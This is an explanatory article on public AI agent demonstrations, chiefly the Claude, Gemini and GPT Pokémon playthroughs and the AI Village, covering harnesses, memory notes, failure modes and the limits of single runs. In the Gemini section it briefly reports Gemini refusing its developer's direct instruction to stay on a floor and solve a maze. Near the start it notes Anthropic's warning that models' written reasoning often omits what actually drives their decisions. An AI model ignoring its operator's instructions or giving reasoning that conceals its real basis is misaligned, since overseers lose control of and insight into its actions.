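# Long-running public demonstrations of AI agents: the Pokémon playthroughs and the AI Village

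## How a language model plays a game or uses a computer for weeks

Since early 2025, several groups have let language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work publicly on one large task for weeks or months. The Pokémon playthroughs began in February 2025, when David Hershey of the AI company Anthropic set its Claude model to play the 1996 Game Boy game *Pokémon Red* live on the video-streaming site Twitch. Independent developers soon did the same with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. On 1 April 2025, the charity AI Digest launched the AI Village. It gave a group of models from competing companies their own computers and a shared chat room, and set them open-ended goals.

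Visitors to the Claude stream saw the Game Boy screen beside a column of text. Before each move, the model wrote a paragraph of reasoning, such as a decision to run from a wild creature and save strength for later. It then pressed one or a few buttons and wrote another paragraph. Progress was slow. The model could spend days in a single patch of forest, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*.

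Visitors to the Village see a chat room where the agents write to one another, and the desktops where they click, type and run commands. The agents' goals have included organising a park cleanup, selling merchandise and playing a chess tournament. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the Village now runs for four hours every weekday and has more than fifteen agents, up from four.

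The reasoning text makes these broadcasts easy to follow, but viewers can easily read too much into it. In *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), which announced the model that played on the first stream, Anthropic warned that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of their written reasoning.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, and in most recent cases images, and returns text. It cannot press a button or move a mouse. Ordinary software does that for it, in a cycle that is much the same in both demonstrations:

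1. The software assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of tools, the model's own notes, a record of recent events and the latest screenshot.
2. The model writes some reasoning, then names a tool and its settings, for example "press up, up, right" or "click at these coordinates".
3. The software carries out the instruction, either on the agent's computer or in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy.
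4. The software takes a new screenshot, adds the result to the record and starts the cycle again.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The model receives no information between screenshots. Engadget points out that Claude often sent a few inputs before checking its position. If the first input ran the character into a tree, the game still carried out the rest, and only the next screenshot showed the collision.

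### Why the agent needs notes

The model does not change while it plays. At each turn, it has only the general knowledge it acquired in training and what is in the prompt. The prompt must fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text and images a model can take into account at once. Claude's context window held 200,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one), according to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an independent analysis of the first stream, and a playthrough produces far more than that.

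One remedy is compaction. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* explains that when the window is nearly full, the software asks the model to summarise the whole conversation, then replaces the conversation with the summary. Agents in both demonstrations also keep memory notes, which they write for themselves and which remain when older context drops out. In the Village, after every 40 actions, the software encourages each agent to write down whatever it wants to keep, adds the new entry to the end of the agent's memory and starts a fresh session. Once the memory grows too long, the agent has to rewrite it. Binksmith explains that the organisers refuse very short rewrites because an agent could otherwise erase most of its memory.

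An agent loses whatever it fails to write down. Village agents have sometimes dropped a Twitter account from their notes and never posted again. An anonymous developer who ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on *Pokémon Red* wrote in *Research Notes* (2025) that the models have no sense of how long a puzzle took, so they do not reliably record solutions that took them hours to find.

Text that stays in the context can also be wrong. In the same tests, o3 misjudged the position of some objects by a few squares and then spent hundreds of actions on the empty squares, because the mistaken positions in its context influenced it more than the screen did.

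A larger context window does not remove the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, but Google's paper *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the Pokémon agent tended to repeat past actions and make fewer new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. The paper calls this observation anecdotal.

### Harness and step

The software around the model is called its harness. It determines what the model receives, which tools it has, how its notes work and what advice it gets. Hershey uses the word in roughly this sense in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in January 2026. A strong harness gives the model a lot of help, such as text maps and automatic route-finding, while a weak one gives it little.

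Much of the help that developers give the models is with sight. Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, says the first difficulty for a language model in a game is "What do these pixels mean?" Developers have mostly dealt with this by reading facts from the game's memory and passing them to the model as text or coloured squares. The developer in *Research Notes* concluded that the models needed an overlay marking passable ground in one colour and obstacles in another, and even then they tried to walk through the obstacles. A line of text giving the character's location mattered just as much. The models hallucinated a location when they didn't have this line, stating as fact something with no basis in their input, and their output sometimes disputed the line when they did have it.

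BGR's *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession* quotes the Claude channel's description of the model as playing "entirely on its own". That is fair as a description of the moves, which no human chose, but it leaves out the software harness. Binksmith argues that when a harness is built for one particular game, it is hard to tell how much of the problem the model has solved and how much a clever programmer has. The Village therefore uses a general harness, although this somewhat reduces performance on any one task.

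Harnesses also differ in what counts as a step. A step is one turn of the loop, which may contain one button press or several. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) defined a step as one press and found that skilled human players needed about 11,000 steps to reach the game's second gym. On the Claude stream, one action was a stretch of reasoning followed by a sequence of presses, and the model took about 35,000 actions, or some 140 hours, to win three badges. These two counts can't be usefully compared because they measure different units. Google's researchers reported hours for Gemini to account for differences in how long models take per action, but hours also depend on the speed of the company's servers.

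### The game

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are two nearly identical versions of one role-playing game. The player looks down on a world of square tiles and walks a character from town to town, using four arrow keys and buttons to confirm, cancel and open the menu. The player catches creatures called Pokémon and sends them into turn-based fights. Some types of Pokémon have an advantage over others, as in rock-paper-scissors (water beats fire, for instance), and Pokémon that win fights grow stronger.

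The player must earn eight badges, one from the leader of each of eight gyms, before attempting the final five battles in a row against the Elite Four and the Champion. The route between gyms passes through caves and buildings laid out as mazes, and past obstacles that the player can clear only with the right item or skill. For example, a small tree blocks the way to the third gym. To get past it, according to Pleines and colleagues, the player must obtain the item that teaches the move Cut, have a Pokémon that can learn it, find the right menu and use the move while facing the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this. Later, the player has to push boulders across a cave floor onto switches, and a boulder pushed into a corner stays stuck until the player leaves and returns.

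No mistake ends the game. If all the player's Pokémon faint, the character reappears at the last Pokémon Center it used (a place that heals them) and keeps its badges and items. A weak player therefore just takes longer or stops making progress. A child needs perhaps 20 to 40 hours to finish, and *Claude Plays Pokemon* gives about 26 hours for an average player.

Six places come up again and again in the records of the streams:

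| Place | When the player gets there | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Mt. Moon | Between the first and second badges | Finding a way through a cave maze on several floors |
| Cerulean City | Second badge | Beating the gym leader Misty, and running an errand outside town that opens the road onward |
| Silph Co. | Before the gym in Saffron City opens | Searching an office tower full of locked doors and floor tiles that teleport the player |
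| Safari Zone | Around the middle of the game | Crossing a park that ejects visitors after a fixed number of steps, to obtain the means of crossing water and moving boulders |
| Cinnabar Mansion | Before the gym on Cinnabar Island | Working switches that open some doors and shut others, to find the key to the gym |
| Victory Road | After the eighth badge | Solving boulder puzzles in the last cave before the final battles |

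A player can complete some parts of the game in either order, such as Silph Co. and the Safari Zone. The models also start with some knowledge of the game. Anthropic did not train Claude to play it, but Claude could already name the gym leaders in order.

### Why people watched

Hershey's project was partly inspired by *Twitch Plays Pokémon*, a stream of *Pokémon Red* that an anonymous programmer launched in February 2014. Viewers typed commands into the Twitch chat, and the software passed them to one shared character. By the time they finished the game on 1 March, 1,165,140 people had taken part, according to the Guinness World Records entry *Most users to input a command to play a live streamed videogame*. The streams of models playing Pokémon drew a smaller but devoted following, with hundreds of thousands of comments between them by early 2026.

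Pokémon also interested researchers as a test. Conventional tests grade a model's answers to single questions, but Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that Pokémon can be used to track reasoning, decisions and progress toward a goal over a long period, which is closer to what people now want from agents. Such long-horizon tasks take thousands of actions that depend on one another, so an early error can still do damage days later. Hershey told Engadget that he had been looking for this kind of setting. He said he could have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow, but that would only have tested how well the model follows instructions, which Anthropic already knew.

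The Village organisers wanted to find out what happens when the goals change as well. The agents keep their memory from one goal to the next, and Binksmith's open questions include what kind of culture emerges in the group and whether it changes over the months.

### What one run can establish

When a model finishes the game on a stream, it shows that the model can do so with that harness. Measuring how often it would finish requires repeated runs under fixed conditions. The streams mostly address whether a model can finish at all. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026), a viewer's report, treats the Claude stream as a simple yes-or-no test of whether Claude can beat *Pokémon Red*.

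For comparison, Pleines and colleagues trained a small program on the early game by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). They repeated the training five times from different random starts and tested each result over 30 episodes. At its best, their baseline agent reached Cerulean City in 85% of episodes and beat Misty in 27%. The rate for beating Misty varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Watching a single episode would have shown very little about how often the agent succeeded.

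Repeated runs were practical there because the game environment ran at about 390 button presses a second. Claude took roughly one action every 14 seconds. The developer in *Research Notes* paid about $30 per 2,000 steps. At that rate, thirty runs of 35,000 steps would cost around $16,000, take 4,200 hours at the pace of the Claude stream, and still not get near the end of the game. The discussion around *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) acknowledges that Pokémon is too long and expensive to serve as a rigorous benchmark, and that nobody knows for certain how earlier versions of Claude would have done in the latest harness.

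*SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts frames of game time, which distinguishes models that a plain record of success would rank equal. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge of *Pokémon Blue* in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140, against a human record of about 40,435. A single fast run does not show that a model would succeed reliably over repeated attempts.

One reader, commenting on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), concedes that an unrepeated run lacks statistical power but still counts the game as useful evidence, because it contains many different tasks whose difficulty people know from childhood. A single playthrough does contain thousands of decisions, and an observer can count how often the agent walks into a wall or mistakes one building for another. But those decisions are not independent. One false line in the agent's notes can shape the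 next several hundred decisions, and a second run of the same model without that line might look quite different.

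## Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Pokémon Red, February to May 2025

Claude Plays Pokémon began in June 2024 as a side project by David Hershey, who worked with Anthropic's customers. Many of them were building agents, and he wanted to practise building them himself. A colleague had already tried connecting Claude to the game. Hershey took up the idea because it seemed the most fun, he recalls in MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), an interview from the stream's first days. He tried some published agent designs, then wrote his own.

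Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, got outside and wandered. The upgraded 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 obtained its first Pokémon and went a little further. Hershey considered putting that version on Twitch, but he thought the experiment would last about 12 hours, so he kept posting clips to an internal Anthropic chat channel. According to Coombes in *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*, the agent kept trying to run away from battles early on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Brock, the first gym leader, within hours and Misty, the second, days later.

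Some of this improvement must have come from the model. Hershey had filled the prompt with warnings against particular mistakes, and he says that when a new model arrived, he most often deleted them and the model then played better. But he was also reworking the harness during those months, so the gap between the June 2024 and February 2025 attempts reflects changes to both the model and the harness.

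### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 included a chart of the new model beating three gym leaders in Pokémon Red over tens of thousands of actions, while the older Sonnet models stopped near the start. Anthropic credited Claude 3.7 with "trying multiple strategies and questioning previous assumptions". It described the harness in one line, as basic memory, images of the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. It did not state how many runs the chart was based on, or whether the older models had used the same harness.

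Hershey was more cautious. In the week of the launch, he told The Information that he doubted the model would finish. He expected that even if Claude got through Mt. Moon, it would struggle with the Safari Zone's step limit because it was poor at finding short routes. He told Engadget that Claude 3.7 would still act on a wrong guess for hours, an improvement on earlier models, which would have done so indefinitely.

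### The first public harness

Hershey deliberately kept the harness fairly simple and had removed parts of it over time. Each turn began with a short standing prompt. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in *Claude Plays Pokemon*, this prompt was mostly advice on using the tools, with a few reminders, such as telling Claude not to trust its own knowledge of the game. The full prompt also contained Claude's notes, a summary of earlier play and the record of recent actions.

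After each move, Claude received a screenshot with an overlay marking the squares the character could walk on. It also received text, which the software read directly from the game's memory, listing the character's location, coordinates, money, badges and items, and each Pokémon's level, health and moves. Hershey calls this text "pretty minor", but it was probably more important than that, because the models in *Research Notes* invented locations when they had no such text.

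Claude could then use three tools:

- The emulator tool took a list of button presses and pauses, carried it out and returned a new screenshot.
- The navigator took the coordinates of a square on the current screen, worked out the shortest walkable route and pressed the buttons. If no route existed, it returned an error. Hershey added it because Claude could point to where it wanted to go but had trouble working out how that differed from where it was.
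- The knowledge base tool let Claude add, edit or delete sections of its own notes. The sections covered its current status, progress, objectives and inventory.

The knowledge base was part of the prompt, so Claude saw its notes at every action. In one entry from Cerulean City, Claude wrote that the character was at the entrance of the Pokémon Center and that it planned to heal the team there, but the building was an ordinary house. Claude corrected the mistake a few steps later, after it tried to enter and nothing happened. In the same entry, Claude noted that it had previously mistaken the bike shop for the Pokémon Center.

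Every 30 actions, the software replaced their record with a summary that Claude wrote. Claude had taken 16,884 actions when Hershey gave the interview, about three days into the stream, which implies more than 500 summaries. Hershey explained that a summary becomes bloated if it has to preserve everything, so the knowledge base held the information Claude needed for longer. He was not sure that this was the best arrangement.

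After each summary, a second call to a language model reviewed the knowledge base for contradictions, outdated information and gaps, then sent comments to the Claude that was playing. Viewers knew this reviewer as Critique Claude. Such a review can catch contradictory notes more easily than notes that are consistent but wrong.

### Days in Mt. Moon

The fullest early record of the stream is a March 2025 forum post, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, and the replies from other viewers. The post counts a short test as run 1, but some of the replies number the runs differently. By the post's numbering, run 2 took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, and run 3 took about 69.

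The cave has only a few floors. Claude walked in circles, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and inched along solid walls looking for exits. It repeatedly chose a dead end because the dead end was closer than the correct route.

Claude's notes did not stop this, and one viewer thought they made some of it worse. Claude had written that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no way through the eastern wall, yet it tried the wall again whenever it saw it. It also tended to go back to places that its notes mentioned often. Once, it reached a ladder it had rarely found before, then decided to run back to one it had seen hundreds of times. This is a bad way to explore a maze because each visit to a place produces more text about it, which makes another visit more likely.

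In run 3, after about 25 hours in Mt. Moon, Claude lost a battle and all its Pokémon fainted. The character reappeared at a Pokémon Center on the near side of the cave. Claude wrongly concluded that it had got through Mt. Moon and deleted all its notes on the route. Engadget and the forum post both report the mistake and the deletion, but Engadget describes the fainting as deliberate, a new method Claude had found for escaping the cave, while the forum post describes an ordinary defeat.

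Claude certainly began to lose on purpose during that run. One viewer traced the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the map:

1. Claude knew, correctly, that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City.
2. The game uses the name Route 4 for the path on both sides of Mt. Moon.
3. Claude was on the near side, and inferred that it could reach the city along Route 4 without crossing the cave.
4. Whenever it wandered into the cave and approached the far exit, it treated this as a detour. It let its Pokémon faint so that the game would return it to the near side, where it resumed its search for a path that did not exist.

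Viewers called this the blackout strategy. *On Getting Unstuck*, an essay from 2026, explains it differently, saying Claude thought blacking out might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center. Both explanations could be true, since Claude could have had the two ideas at different times. Either way, the strategy undid progress. Justis Mills, who wrote about the episode in detail, argued in the replies that it was not a sign of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). He saw it as a search that had become stuck on the best option nearby.

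The viewer who identified the Route 4 mistake thought there was "basically zero" chance that Claude would question it. Claude got out at about 69 hours. According to another reply, Critique Claude detected that the agent was in a loop, and Claude then decided to go through the cave. If that account is right, the correction came from the harness after the playing model had failed for days to correct itself.

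The developers had also given Claude a new memory system after run 2, with separate short-term and long-term files that it could edit and archive. A regular viewer quoted in the post thought this improved navigation, but Claude could still delete correct notes when it thought it had finished.

### Bill, and what came after him

The developers abandoned Run 2 after 35,000 actions, with Claude stuck in Cerulean City, on the far side of Mt. Moon. The player has to visit Bill, a character who lives outside the city, to open the road onward. Claude never worked this out. It kept walking in circles, entering the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken, without trying anything else.

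One viewer described a run that ended in the same city, probably this one, although the viewer called it the first. By the end, the knowledge base contained almost nothing but false statements about how far Claude had progressed and what it should do next. Claude based each new plan on these statements because it had no reliable record to use instead. It had also become fixated on the city's southern wall. The stream's administrator remarked that "some runs just are cursed" and set up a poll on whether to reset the game.

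The forum post also reports that run 2 reached Vermilion City, the next town to the south. This is hard to reconcile with the Bill account, because the visit to Bill comes before Vermilion City. Either way, run 2 earned two badges in about as many actions as the run in Anthropic's chart took to earn three, so the same model could do better or worse from one attempt to the next.

After visiting Bill, Claude still had trouble leaving Cerulean City. The way south goes through a burgled house and out the back. Claude had marked the house as explored without looking at the back half, according to *Research Notes*, and it missed the exit for days. When it got through, it jumped down a ledge and trapped itself in the city again. It had wanted to talk to a character outside the gym, according to GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red is going as well*.

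Claude's next stop was the S.S. Anne, a ship whose captain gives the player the move Cut. Claude had received an instruction to walk "up the gangplank", so it wrote in its notes that it should press up when near the ship, but the player has to walk down to board. Once inside, Claude became convinced that various passengers were the captain and spent hours trying to talk to them.

By late April 2025, Claude was back in Mt. Moon. More than 100 times, it had tried to cross the cave, failed to find the way, and used a Pokémon that could dig to return to the entrance. Coombes, who visited the stream after a month, saw Pokémon at levels 36 and 39 on Claude's team, while The Information had seen a wild opponent in the cave at level 10, so strength in battle was clearly not what held Claude back. Claude 3.7 never finished the game, and Anthropic did not produce a model that did until 2026.

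### How likely is a false note?

A rough calculation helps to explain why long runs are so vulnerable. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody measured them on the stream. Suppose an agent takes 35,000 actions and writes a summary every 100 actions, for a total of 350 summaries. Suppose also that each summary has a 1% chance of recording a false belief, independently of the others. The chance that all 350 are free of false beliefs is 0.99 multiplied by itself 350 times, or about 3%:

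P(at least one false belief) = 1 − 0.99³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97

An agent that is right 99% of the time when it writes a summary will therefore almost certainly record something false during the run, and will do so three or four times on average. If it wrote a summary every 30 actions, as on the Claude stream, it would write about 1,167 summaries and record an average of nearly 12 false beliefs.

The calculation covers whether a false belief enters the record, but not how long it stays there. Claude did correct some mistakes, such as taking a house for a Pokémon Center. If each later summary had a 1% chance of removing any given false belief, the chance that at least one remained at the end of the run would fall from 97% to about 62%. With a 10% chance of removal, it would fall to about 10%. The rate of correction therefore matters as much as the rate of error, which is a reason to have a critic.

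Assuming that errors are independent also makes the agent look more reliable than it is. A false belief about the location of the exit affects where the agent goes, what it sees and what it writes next, so one error makes others more likely. Errors also differ greatly in how long they delay the agent. Claude lost a few steps over a mistaken house, but days over its mistake about Route 4.

Hershey's prompt was written so that Claude would rely on its notes over its own knowledge of the game, because that knowledge was often misleading. The Route 4 episode, in which a true fact about the game led Claude astray, supports this decision. However, the instruction may also have made false notes harder to correct, because it gave Claude a reason to discount things it knew that could have exposed them.

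### Three models on the same game

The stream alone could not show whether these problems were specific to Claude. *Research Notes*, by an anonymous developer, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 using a harness based on the basic version Hershey had published, which was simpler than the one on the stream.

All three models had trouble finding the stairs out of the first room, which are in the back right corner. They usually walked to the bed or a potted plant, stated confidently that the stairs were there, and wandered for 50 to 70 actions or more until they found the stairs by accident. Only o3 ever identified the staircase and went straight to it, in one of several attempts. In another, it spent hundreds of actions in the room, mistaking the bed for a staircase.

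Claude had the poorest vision of the models. When the developer asked it to draw a map of Viridian Forest while it stood in tall grass, it drew almost solid forest with no useful landmarks. It also struggled to distinguish the small tree that the player can cut down from ordinary trees, and the developer thought this had stopped the stream. Gemini was better at noticing Pokémon Centers and the red mats that mark exits, and slightly better at telling characters apart, but it still saw buildings where there was only open ground.

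o3 kept track of its context best, and this worked against it when the context was wrong. It once held to a mistaken idea about a Pokémon Center for 800 actions, at a cost of around $100. Claude was noticeably more willing to declare its earlier statements nonsense and start again, which the developer considered perhaps its greatest advantage.

The three models also shared a failure that had little to do with vision. Their knowledge of the game included the fact that Professor Oak, who starts the story, first appears in the grass north of the starting town. Yet they often mistook his laboratory assistant for him and used hundreds of actions trying to advance the story, even after speaking to the assistant more than once. The developer concluded that the models could not weight their own knowledge of the game above stray text in their context.

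The developer then added a series of aids, with mixed results:

| Addition | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates printed on the screenshot | Claude did not know which square was which, so it used the navigator badly | Better use of the navigator, but still only now and then |
| Permanent labels for doors and other places | The models forgot where they had been | A small gain, although a wrong label could distract a model for hundreds of actions |
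| Coloured squares on ground already visited | The models kept retracing their steps | Little effect until the prompt recommended a "depth-first search" of mazes; Claude then searched well for a while and gave up near the exit |
| A second model that gave hints | The models fell into loops | Helpful overall, but it sometimes adopted a hallucination from the player and repeated it |
| Maps that the models drew in text characters | The models had no sense of an area's layout | Often nonsense, and probably harmful |

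Mentioning "depth-first search" in the prompt had a larger effect than the coloured squares alone. The phrase is a programming term for following one branch of a maze to its end before trying another. Claude could search sensibly when the prompt named a method, but did not start such a search by itself.

These tests are better than a comparison between two streams because the models had nearly the same tools and information, though the input was arranged differently for each. Gemini did not consistently process the screenshot unless the developer joined all the text together and put it before the image. o3 tended to overlook information returned by a tool, so the developer moved that information into a separate message. Even a developer who wants an identical harness has to adapt it to each model, and an adaptation that suits one model better than another will affect the result.

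The developer did not name a clear winner. Claude's vision was too poor to rank it above Gemini, but Gemini's lead on its own stream might have come from something as minor as recognising the tree, which the developer had not tested. Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* later in 2025 with a stronger harness. The tests in *Research Notes* were short, and the developer reported impressions instead of counting successes over repeated runs. They are therefore weak evidence about which model is best, though they are good evidence that certain failures occur in all three.

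Cost was part of the reason the developer spent so much time testing aids instead of just letting a model run. The developer estimated that getting through Mt. Moon might take 50,000 steps and cost about $1,500, but at the rate given elsewhere in the same notes, $30 per 2,000 steps, it would cost $750. The 800 actions o3 took on its mistake cost far more than either figure implies, so the price evidently depended heavily on the model. At any of these rates, an individual could not easily afford to repeat whole playthroughs.

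### Would a six-year-old do better?

The March post *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* judged that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. In a reply, Sam Marks said he thought this was overconfident about children's ability. When he played *Pokémon Red* at eight or nine, he could not get out of the first room, just like Claude 3.0 Sonnet. To leave, the player has to stand on a carpet and press down, which isn't obvious. Other players had told similar stories online. One had mistaken the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall. Another saw the whole team faint at Mt. Moon, assumed the game was lost and deleted the saved file, an error similar to Claude's deletion of its cave notes.

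Marks argued more broadly that people also get stuck on trivial obstacles and get past them by asking someone or searching the internet, neither of which Claude could do. Another reader, who had helped test games before release, added that games seem intuitive to people because designers watch players get stuck and then change the game, which nobody had done for language models.

The post's author replied that people are much better at getting unstuck because they try new things and learn from their mistakes, and that a six-year-old who persisted for as long as Claude would get much further. Another reader had played games as a child without understanding their language, and remembered holding false ideas about what the items did. But after about five similar failures, that reader would suspect something was wrong and begin to experiment. Walking also became automatic for the child, so the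 one step that kept failing stood out. Claude reasons at the same length about every move, so an obstacle stands out no more than anything else.

Readers also disputed the figure of 26 hours for an average player, which comes from a website where people report their own times. The figure leaves out players who gave up, and the people who report their times are likely to be keen players. The author partly agreed but argued that keen players are a reasonable comparison, because Claude had read a great deal about the game and never stopped trying.

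Marks later said he would have had little to complain about if the post had said nine years old. He preferred to consider memory, sight and executive function separately. The post used "executive function" to mean setting goals, choosing between them and changing course. Claude's visual memory did seem to him worse than a six-year-old's. He thought its executive function might be as good as a person's, but that its weak memory and sight made this hard to judge. The stream partly supports the separation, since an agent that cannot recognise a place will retrace its steps however well it plans. The deleted cave notes fit it less well, because Claude could read the name of its location in the text beside the screenshot and still concluded that it had got through the cave.

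One reader suggested streaming a six-year-old playing *Pokémon Red* alone, without internet or adult help. Without such a comparison, both sides were relying largely on their childhood memories.

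## Gemini and GPT finish the game with more help, April to December 2025

The Claude stream inspired Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, to start Gemini Plays Pokémon. He thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far a language model could get with the right tools. His stream began on 28 March 2025, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*. Gemini finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours. A second run, which began on 22 May, took 406.5 hours.

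Zhang described the harness on a page about the stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and an appendix to Google's paper *Gemini 2.5* gives more detail. Together, the two accounts show fairly clearly which work the model did and which the software did for it.

### A game turned into text

Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on standard tests of vision, but it could make little use of the pixels on a Game Boy screen. Zhang therefore supplied facts from the game's memory as text, together with a screenshot that had a grid drawn over it. By the end of the first run, the harness had these parts:

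| Part | What it gave Gemini | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Game data | The character's position, the state of the team and other facts, as text | Reading the screen |
| Labelled tiles | The type of each square, such as water, grass or a tree that the player can cut, and the squares that lead to another map | Recognising objects |
| Text map | Every square Gemini had already seen, with a count of its visits | Remembering the layout of an area |
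| Summaries | A summary every 100 turns, and a further compression of the summaries every 1,000 | Remembering earlier play |
| Goals | Three main goals, plus backup plans and plans for exploration and the team | Keeping hold of a plan |
| Pathfinder | Routes from a separate instance of Gemini | Working out a route in the middle of play |
| Boulder puzzle strategist | Solutions from another separate instance | Working out a long series of pushes |
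| Guidance Gemini | Criticism from a third instance, every 25 turns | Noticing its own mistakes |

During one stretch of the game, Zhang removed all images from the prompt, and Gemini played roughly as well without them. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google's paper, points out that a developer would naturally assume the model needs to see the screen, and that this result came to light only because Gemini read pixel fonts poorly. This was one informal test, and Google's researchers give no figures for it, but it suggests that Gemini's two completions are very weak evidence about whether the model could play from the picture alone, as a person does.

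The text map hid each area until Gemini had explored it, and its prompt included an instruction to explore. That instruction may have mattered a good deal, as the advice on searching did in *Research Notes*.

Some viewers thought the map was cheating. Zhang replied that people build a mental map as they play, which current models cannot do by themselves. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* also describes the map as making up for a lack of spatial awareness. The comparison with people is only partly fair, because a person's mental map contains mistakes, while Zhang's software copied each square from the game's memory, so Gemini could not record a wall where there was a door. Claude had to write down what it believed about Mt. Moon, and some of that was false.

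Gemini had no notebook like Claude's. In June 2025, Zhang's list of possible improvements still included letting the model write down important things. Apart from the map, Gemini's long-term memory consisted of summaries and goals, and both could contain false statements.

### Help from the same model

The pathfinder was unusual because it was a second instance of Gemini, not an ordinary program. Zhang prompted it to simulate a search in its reasoning and check the result against the map. It could use breadth-first search, for example, which spreads outward from the starting square one move at a time until it reaches the target. The pathfinder often worked from more than 100,000 tokens of text, and it found routes of up to 50 actions, or 150 in extreme cases. It got Gemini through a maze of spinners, floor tiles that send the character sliding, on the first attempt.

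The ability to find these routes therefore came from Gemini, and the harness contributed only a separate prompt with a single task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, could not find routes of similar length and often failed on simpler ones.

Zhang added the boulder puzzle strategist late in the first run, after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road by itself and while it was making slow progress on the other two. The strategist's prompt explained how boulders move and how to check a solution, and the model worked out the pushes in its reasoning. Gemini had written most of the text of both specialist prompts.

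Guidance Gemini read the same context as the model that was playing, pointed out apparent hallucinations and suggested what to do next. Zhang called these suggestions a walkthrough, but they came from Gemini's training and were often wrong or incomplete. He had considered supplying a real walkthrough but decided it would be unfair.

### From 813 hours to 406

Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run. He added the pathfinder on 14 April, when Gemini was stuck in a spinner maze in the Rocket Hideout, an underground base in the middle of the game. He edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes across several floors, because it hallucinated when it tried. He also added a reminder to use the move Surf when a long route crossed water.

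Zhang wrote that these changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and that only one was a specific hint. He told Gemini that the player must talk to a certain opponent twice to get the key to the Rocket Hideout's lift, which is a bug in the original game. He seems to have left out at least one other specific hint. According to the April 2025 forum post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, he also directly instructed Gemini to stay on the floor with the spinner maze and solve it, but Gemini refused and left the floor.

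Zhang finalized the harness before the second run. He started on 17 May, then restarted on 22 May so that viewers could compare Gemini with the newly released Claude 4 from the same point in the game. He said he would intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, and would then fix the problem and start again from the beginning. A completed second run would therefore be free of interventions, but any attempt that hit such a limitation would not count.

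Gemini took about 106,500 actions to finish the first run and 36,801 to finish the second. It needed 17 attempts to get the required items from the Safari Zone in the first run and five in the second. The second run also included the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor cave with boulders and strong currents, which Gemini had bypassed the first time. Google's researchers think it is probably the hardest dungeon in the game.

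However, at least three things changed between the runs: the tools were available from the start, the model was a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model had a new instruction to act like someone who had never played before. Chance also affected the results, as it had in Claude's very different attempts at the same cave. With only one run of each kind, nobody can say how much of the saving came from the harness.

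Google's researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash using the same harness. They found that the choice of model strongly affected performance, even with Zhang's tools, and that Flash needed more actions to achieve its goals, though it took each one faster.

### Persistence and poor judgement

Gemini could keep to a goal for a long time. In one run, it lost to the gym leader Misty, whose water Pokémon had an advantage over its fire Pokémon. It then spent more than 24 hours training two others strong against water, raising them by about 25 levels in total, and won the rematch. Google's researchers cite this as an example of coherent long-term planning. It shows that Gemini kept its goal through many summaries, though a day is a long time to train for one gym.

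A better example of reasoning came from a fault in the harness. On the Cycling Road, a slope pushes the character south unless something is in the way. The only way to walk out of two squares there is north, against the slope, which a player can do by pressing buttons quickly. Zhang's software put delays between button presses, so Gemini could not walk out. It also tried an item for leaving caves and the move Dig, but neither worked. After four hours, it thought of Fly, a move that carries the player to any town already visited. Google's researchers argue that Gemini could not have learned this solution from existing accounts of the game, because the trap does not exist in normal play.

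Gemini's judgement was still erratic at the end of the second run. It needed seven attempts to win the final battles, and after some of its defeats it spent hours going through Victory Road again when it could have flown straight to the entrance of the Elite Four. It also treated an item called Full Heal as if it restored health, though the item only cures conditions such as poison and paralysis. When someone asked it directly what Full Heal does, it answered correctly.

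### Repetition and false goals

Google's researchers took Gemini's repetition of past actions in very long contexts as a sign that finding a fact in a long text is a different ability from using the text to plan many steps. *Gemini 2.5* also reports lower test scores at longer lengths. On MRCR-V2, a test of reasoning over long texts, the model scored 58.0% with up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% with a million. Its score on LOFT, a hard retrieval test, fell less, from 87.0% to 69.8%.

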